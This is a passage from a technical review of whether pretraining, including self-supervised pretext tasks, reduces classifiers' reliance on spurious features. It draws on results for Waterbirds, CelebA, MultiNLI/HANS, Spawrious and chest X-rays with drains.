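Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 networks on Waterbirds and 78 on CelebA, using many architectures and kinds of pretraining. With a new head, worst-group accuracy rose almost linearly with ordinary accuracy on biased test data. The relationship was much weaker with the original head. On Waterbirds, many networks with the original head had a worst-group accuracy of about 20%, largely regardless of their average accuracy. On CelebA, the best worst-group accuracy with an original head was 51%, from an older ResNet-101 rather than one of the networks with the highest average accuracy. A new head raised the best CelebA result to 92.2%.

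Strong pretraining can still improve the finished classifier. With its original head, a ConvNeXt-Large reached 88.9% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds, compared with 68.9% for the standard ResNet-50. But the ConvNeXt-Large was pretrained with labels, so a pretext task can't explain the improvement.

Language models give better evidence for self-supervised pretraining, because their usual pretext task is to predict missing words. Izmailov and colleagues trained BERT on MultiNLI from three starting points:

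| Starting weights | Average accuracy | Worst group, original head | Worst group, new head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 59.1% | 26.0% | 45.4% |
| Pretrained on English Wikipedia and books | 82.3% | 66.1% | 73.8% |
| Pretrained on Wikipedia in many languages | 80.5% | 62.1% | 72.0% |

With the original head, pretraining raised worst-group accuracy by 36 to 40 points. Part of that gain is a general improvement, since average accuracy also rose by over 20 points, but the gap between average and worst-group accuracy fell too, from 33 points to 16 with English text. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the pretext task from the effect of the text, because the network with random weights never processed the outside text.

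Unlike the bird features, the features that MultiNLI requires were not usable straight after pretraining. A new head on BERT's original features scored only 37.4% on the worst group, compared with 73.8% after BERT was trained on the biased labels. Pretraining apparently gave BERT a good starting point for learning the core feature but did not put that feature in a form that a linear head could use.

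### Unfamiliar inputs and biased labels

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, distinguish two reasons a classifier fails when conditions change. It may extrapolate badly, for example from daytime photographs to ones taken at night. Or its training data may be biased. If 90% of the cats in the data are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors, the classifier may rely on the setting and fail when the proportions are reversed, even though it has trained on every combination. The paper's rule of thumb is that pretraining helps with extrapolation but not with bias.

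They support it with a theorem about a linear classifier that minimises the logistic loss. The training inputs don't vary in every direction, so they lie in a subspace W. If the loss has a minimum, gradient descent from starting weights w₀ ends at

ŵ = w* + P⊥w₀,

where w* depends only on the training data and P⊥w₀ is the part of the starting weights perpendicular to W. Pretraining enters only through w₀. It can change predictions for inputs outside W, but for inputs inside W the training data settle everything.

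Suppose shape and colour are each +1 or −1 and always agree in the training data, and 10% of the labels are wrong. (Without such errors the loss would have no minimum.) Training from zero weights gives each feature a weight of 1.1, so the two cancel out when they disagree. If pretraining has already given shape a weight of 2 and colour a weight of zero, training ends with weights of 2.1 and 0.1, and the classifier follows shape when they disagree. If the training data also include bias-conflicting examples, in which shape and colour disagree, the data determine both weights and the advantage from pretraining disappears.

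The theorem assumes that pretraining changes only the weights on fixed features, but pretraining could also help by changing the features themselves. In the earlier example of a biased head, shape matched the label in 90% of images and got a weight of 2.2, against 5.3 for colour. If pretraining made shape readable in 99.9% of images, its weight would rise to ln(0.999/0.001), or about 6.9, and the head would follow shape despite the biased labels. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a benefit under biased labels, but whether pretraining helps in practice depends on how often it improves the core feature that much.

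### Tinted photographs and upside-down ones

A pretrained model is usually more accurate on all test data, which can look like reduced reliance on a spurious feature. To separate the two, Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured effective robustness. They trained baseline models from scratch and fitted a line that predicts accuracy on the changed test data from accuracy on ordinary test data. The effective robustness of a model is its distance above that line,

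ER = A_changed − Φ( a·Φ⁻¹(A_ordinary) + b ),

where the A's are accuracies, a and b are the slope and intercept of the line, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which makes the relationship straighter.

They modified ImageNet in four ways. Two of the changes test for bias:

- In the first, every image has a colour tint. Half of the training images have a tint specific to their class, and the others have a random one. All test images have random tints.
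- In the second, half of the classes are rare in training and common in testing.

The other two changes test extrapolation by tinting only the test images or turning them upside down. Fine-tuned models had substantial effective robustness to these unfamiliar images but almost none to the biases. One model was CLIP, which learned from captions, and the other learned from class labels. The experiment therefore tests the effect of outside data and does not directly test self-supervised tasks.

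The rule also has an exception when the bias is strong. Cohen-Wang and colleagues varied the share of images with a class-specific tint, and effective robustness stayed near zero except at 90%, where it was higher. That was the strongest bias for which they describe a result. They suggest that images with random tints were then so rare that classifying them was close to extrapolation. Most experiments on biased classifiers use even higher ratios. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 at ρ = 99.5%, the 25 bias-conflicting trucks are spread over nine corruptions, about three per corruption, so classifying a truck in fog is also close to extrapolation.

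They also divided real variants of ImageNet into images that could pass for ImageNet photographs and images that could not. Pretraining gave much higher effective robustness on the sketches and artworks that could not pass than on those that could. These results are weaker evidence about bias, because only 162 of the roughly 51,000 sketches could pass, and an image that could pass doesn't necessarily break a spurious correlation.

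CelebA is a more direct test. CLIP fine-tuned on the whole dataset had little effective robustness in recognising blond hair. Cohen-Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned it on just 64 images. Half were photographs of women, and the other half were copies with the hair edited to the opposite colour, so only hair colour predicted the label. This classifier was both accurate and much more robust, even for men, who did not appear in the 64 images. Networks trained from scratch needed many more of these images to reach similar accuracy. Pretraining helped the classifier extend the rule from women to men, but it learned to use hair colour because of the edited images. Making these images requires knowing that hair is the core feature, but not that gender is the spurious one.

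If pretraining and bias correction solve different problems, combining them should help more than either alone. On FMoW, where the test images come from later years and some regions are rare, CLIP pretraining and last-layer retraining each gave some effective robustness, and the combination gave the most. The two methods also corrected errors on mostly different images. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) draw a similar distinction between spurious correlations and attributes missing from the training data. After training more than 10,000 models, they concluded that existing correction methods help with only some kinds of shift.

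Pretraining on other data can also introduce spurious features. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a finding that a network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 reacts strongly to tennis balls, which are a class in ImageNet but not in CIFAR-10, while a network trained only on CIFAR-10 does not. When CLIP was fine-tuned with a low learning rate or for few passes through the data, it kept some effective robustness even to the spurious tint, but it was less accurate overall.

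### When the pretraining images are biased too

Pretraining on the biased dataset itself adds no new combinations of core and spurious features, such as trucks in fog. The 8-to-11-point gain that Zhao and colleagues got from rotation prediction on Corrupted CIFAR-10 must therefore come from extracting more information from the same images, the possibility that the theorem doesn't cover.

Measuring effective robustness would show how much of that gain comes from a general improvement in accuracy. Researchers would compare the network with others that were trained without the pretext task but are equally accurate on biased test images. If the network were no more accurate than the others on unbiased images, the pretext task would have improved its general accuracy without reducing its reliance on spurious features.

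### Language models and rare counterexamples

Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, examined how pretraining helps when the training data contain a few counterexamples. They used two tasks in which shared words are the spurious feature.

In MultiNLI, a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and when the sentences share most of their words, the answer is usually yes. HANS is a test set in which relying on this word overlap fails. For example, "The lawyer who called the doctor left" does not imply "The doctor left", although every word of the second sentence is in the first. In Quora Question Pairs (QQP), a model judges whether two questions mean the same thing, and questions with the same words usually do. The PAWS test set includes pairs in which swapping words changes the meaning,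 such as "flights from Paris to Rome" and "flights from Rome to Paris".

| Model | MultiNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, random weights | 67.9% | 49.9% | 83.0% | 40.6% |
| BERT-base, pretrained | 84.5% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 36.1% |
| BERT-large, pretrained | 86.2% | 71.4% | 91.3% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa-base, pretrained | 87.4% | 74.1% | 91.5% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa-large, pretrained | 89.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 39.5% |

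Pretraining raised accuracy on HANS from chance to as much as 77.1%, but it hardly helped on PAWS, where every model did worse than guessing. RoBERTa scored higher than BERT on HANS, although both have the same architecture and learn by predicting missing words. RoBERTa trained on about ten times as much text, and its training differed in other ways too. The gap between them therefore shows how much a score can change when the kind of pretext task stays the same.

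Only 727 of the 393,000 MultiNLI training pairs are of the kind that HANS tests, in which the first sentence contains every word of the second but does not imply it. To find out whether the models depended on such examples, Tu and colleagues removed non-implied pairs from the training data, beginning with those that shared the most words. Accuracy on HANS fell sharply. With 6.4% of the data removed, most pretrained models were close to chance, like the models without pretraining, and only RoBERTa-large did slightly better. Removing the same number of pairs at random did not change accuracy.

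This pattern also helps explain the failure on PAWS. QQP has only 247 comparable counterexamples, and word swaps are harder to learn. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on about 12,000 examples from each test set, accuracy on HANS quickly reached 100%, while accuracy on PAWS rose slowly to about 90%.

The counterexamples also take longer to learn. Accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI pairs levelled off after about three passes through the data, but accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Nam and colleagues found a similar pattern in image networks, where the loss on bias-conflicting images falls late. However, BERT seems to have learned something general from its rare examples, whereas the Waterbirds network of Sagawa and colleagues memorised them.

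Tu and colleagues also trained BERT on several tasks at once, which is similar to adding a pretext task except that the extra tasks had human labels. The extra tasks raised accuracy on PAWS from 36.1% to 45.9%. When they removed 228 counterexamples from QQP, the main training set, accuracy fell to 38.2%, compared with 44.3% when they removed 228 random pairs. Removing counterexamples from the main extra dataset made little difference. Most of the benefit therefore depended on the few counterexamples in QQP.

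### Counterexamples or bias-aligned examples?

These results seem to conflict with Zhao and colleagues' explanation that self-supervision helps by learning from the plentiful bias-aligned images, but the two explanations may apply to different parts of a classifier. A pretext task can produce shape features from bias-aligned images, but only the bias-conflicting labels train the head to rely on shape over colour. For BERT, the outside text would supply features for word order, and the 727 pairs and others like them would train the classifier to use those features.

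The removal experiment tests only the second half of this account. Tu and colleagues measured finished classifiers and did not fit a new head on balanced data after removing the counterexamples. BERT's features may therefore have remained good, as those of Shi and colleagues' self-supervised encoders did when the correlation was perfect.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by removing the bias-conflicting images from Corrupted CIFAR-10 and then testing rotation prediction with both the original head and a balanced one. If the combined account is right, rotation prediction should still help with the balanced head but hardly at all with the original one. A large gain with the original head would mean that bias-aligned images can also change which feature the classifier uses.

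### Recent encoders on dogs, birds and everyday objects

Recent tests of DINOv2 and masked autoencoders mostly compare ready-made models that differ in several ways at once. *Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models* (2025) compares four encoders on Spawrious, a dataset of four dog breeds in which each breed's usual background changes between training and testing. The classifier on each encoder learned from one synthetic image per class, which the paper's method had generated from the training set. DINOv2 reached 80.8%, compared with 43.1% for CLIP, 36.5% for EVA-02, 32.7% for MoCo-v3 (a contrastive method) and 25% for guessing. When the classifiers learned from one randomly chosen real photograph per class instead, DINOv2 still led, with 68.1%.

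DINOv2 and MoCo-v3 both learn without labels, so the absence of labels can't explain the 48-point gap between them. The gap could come from the pretext task, since DINOv2 combines self-distillation with masked prediction, but DINOv2 also trained on far more images. The test is also unusual in giving the classifier only one photograph per breed. One photograph can't show a breed on several backgrounds, so the training examples provide no evidence against using the background.

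The paper's Waterbirds scores for the synthetic images are less informative than they look. CLIP, EVA-02 and MoCo-v3 all scored between 77.8% and 78.0%, but landbirds make up 77.8% of the test images, so a classifier that always answered "landbird" would do about as well. Only DINOv2 scored clearly higher, at 82.1%.

Results also vary widely when the pretext task stays the same. *$A^2$* (2026) tested DINOv2 encoders of different sizes on two hard versions of Spawrious:

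| Classifier | One-to-one version | Many-to-many version |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, small (21 million parameters), centre crop | 80.2% | 68.4% |
| DINOv2, giant (1.1 billion parameters), centre crop | 72.6% | 61.4% |
| DINOv2, small, random crops | 38.2% | 22.1% |
| ResNet-50, plain training | 71.3% | 58.7% |

The small encoder beat the giant one by 7 points or more on both versions, and the giant one was only slightly ahead of a plainly trained ResNet-50. Cropping made a much bigger difference than size. A centre crop probably keeps the dog in the picture, while a random crop may contain mostly background. It would be a mistake to credit the pretext task for the small DINOv2's 9-point lead over the ResNet-50, because the architecture and pretraining data also differ, and encoder size alone can account for most of a lead that large.

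Masked autoencoders have no clear advantage either. *Corner Cases* (2025) built test images from ImageNet objects with varied backgrounds, positions and sizes. Hiera-Base, a network pretrained as a masked autoencoder, had the same pattern of weaknesses as the other models and performed worst on one group of images. Its architecture differs from theirs, so the experiment can't show whether masked reconstruction caused that result.

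### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

Chest drains are a spurious feature in medical images of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors often treat the condition by inserting a drain, so a network can learn to detect the drain instead of the disease. It then misses patients who have not yet been treated.

Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, built a training set of X-rays in which 75% of the patients with pneumothorax had a drain and 75% of the others did not. They measured AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a random sick patient a higher score than a random healthy one. A DenseNet-121 pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned scored 0.995 on bias-aligned patients but 0.23 on bias-conflicting ones, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

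They then corrected only the scores, separately for patients with and without a drain. If π is the share of sick patients in one of these groups and r is the classifier's score, the corrected score for a common share π* is

r′ = (π*/π)r / [ (π*/π)r + ((1 − π*)/(1 − π))(1 − r) ].

With π* = 50%, a score of 0.75 for a patient with a drain (π = 75%) and a score of 0.25 for a patient without one (π = 25%) both become 0.50. Kina and Petersen fitted a flexible version of this correction to held-out data, which brought AUROC to 0.73 for both bias-aligned and bias-conflicting patients.

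The correction does not change the network, so the original scores must already have contained information about the disease. The classifier was using signs of pneumothorax to some extent, but a drain raised the score so much that it usually determined the prediction. The correction requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain. The exact figures are uncertain because the test set had only 100 images.

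The frozen medical encoders, MedImageInsight and MedSigLIP, did better overall than the DenseNet but did not solve the problem. A classifier on MedImageInsight was still overconfident about disease in patients with a drain and underconfident in patients without one. Both encoders learned from images paired with text, and they differ from the DenseNet in architecture, training data and the use of frozen features, so their better results are not evidence for self-supervised pretext tasks.

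A purely visual pretext task might even make the drain easier to detect. RAD-DINO is an encoder trained with a version of DINOv2 on about 840,000 chest X-rays. *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (2025) suggests that RAD-DINO's training task favours features that follow long, continuous structures such as lines and tubes. Training on reports may capture these features less well, partly because radiologists often leave devices out of their descriptions. Making tubes easier to detect helps when the task is to find a misplaced one, but when the tube is the spurious feature, it would give a head trained on biased labels a clearer shortcut.

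*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) warns that being able to read a hospital or scanner from an encoder's features doesn't prove that a classifier relies on it. Changing the suspected cue while keeping the clinical content the same gives stronger evidence. *RoentMod* (2025) does something similar with a program that edits X-rays to add or change findings. It found that several publicly available models, including foundation models, use unrelated findings as shortcuts, and that adding edited images to the training data removes the shortcut. Researchers could edit chest drains in the same way to compare RAD-DINO with an encoder that has the same architecture but learned from both the same X-rays and their reports. The classifier heads for both encoders would be trained on the same biased labels.
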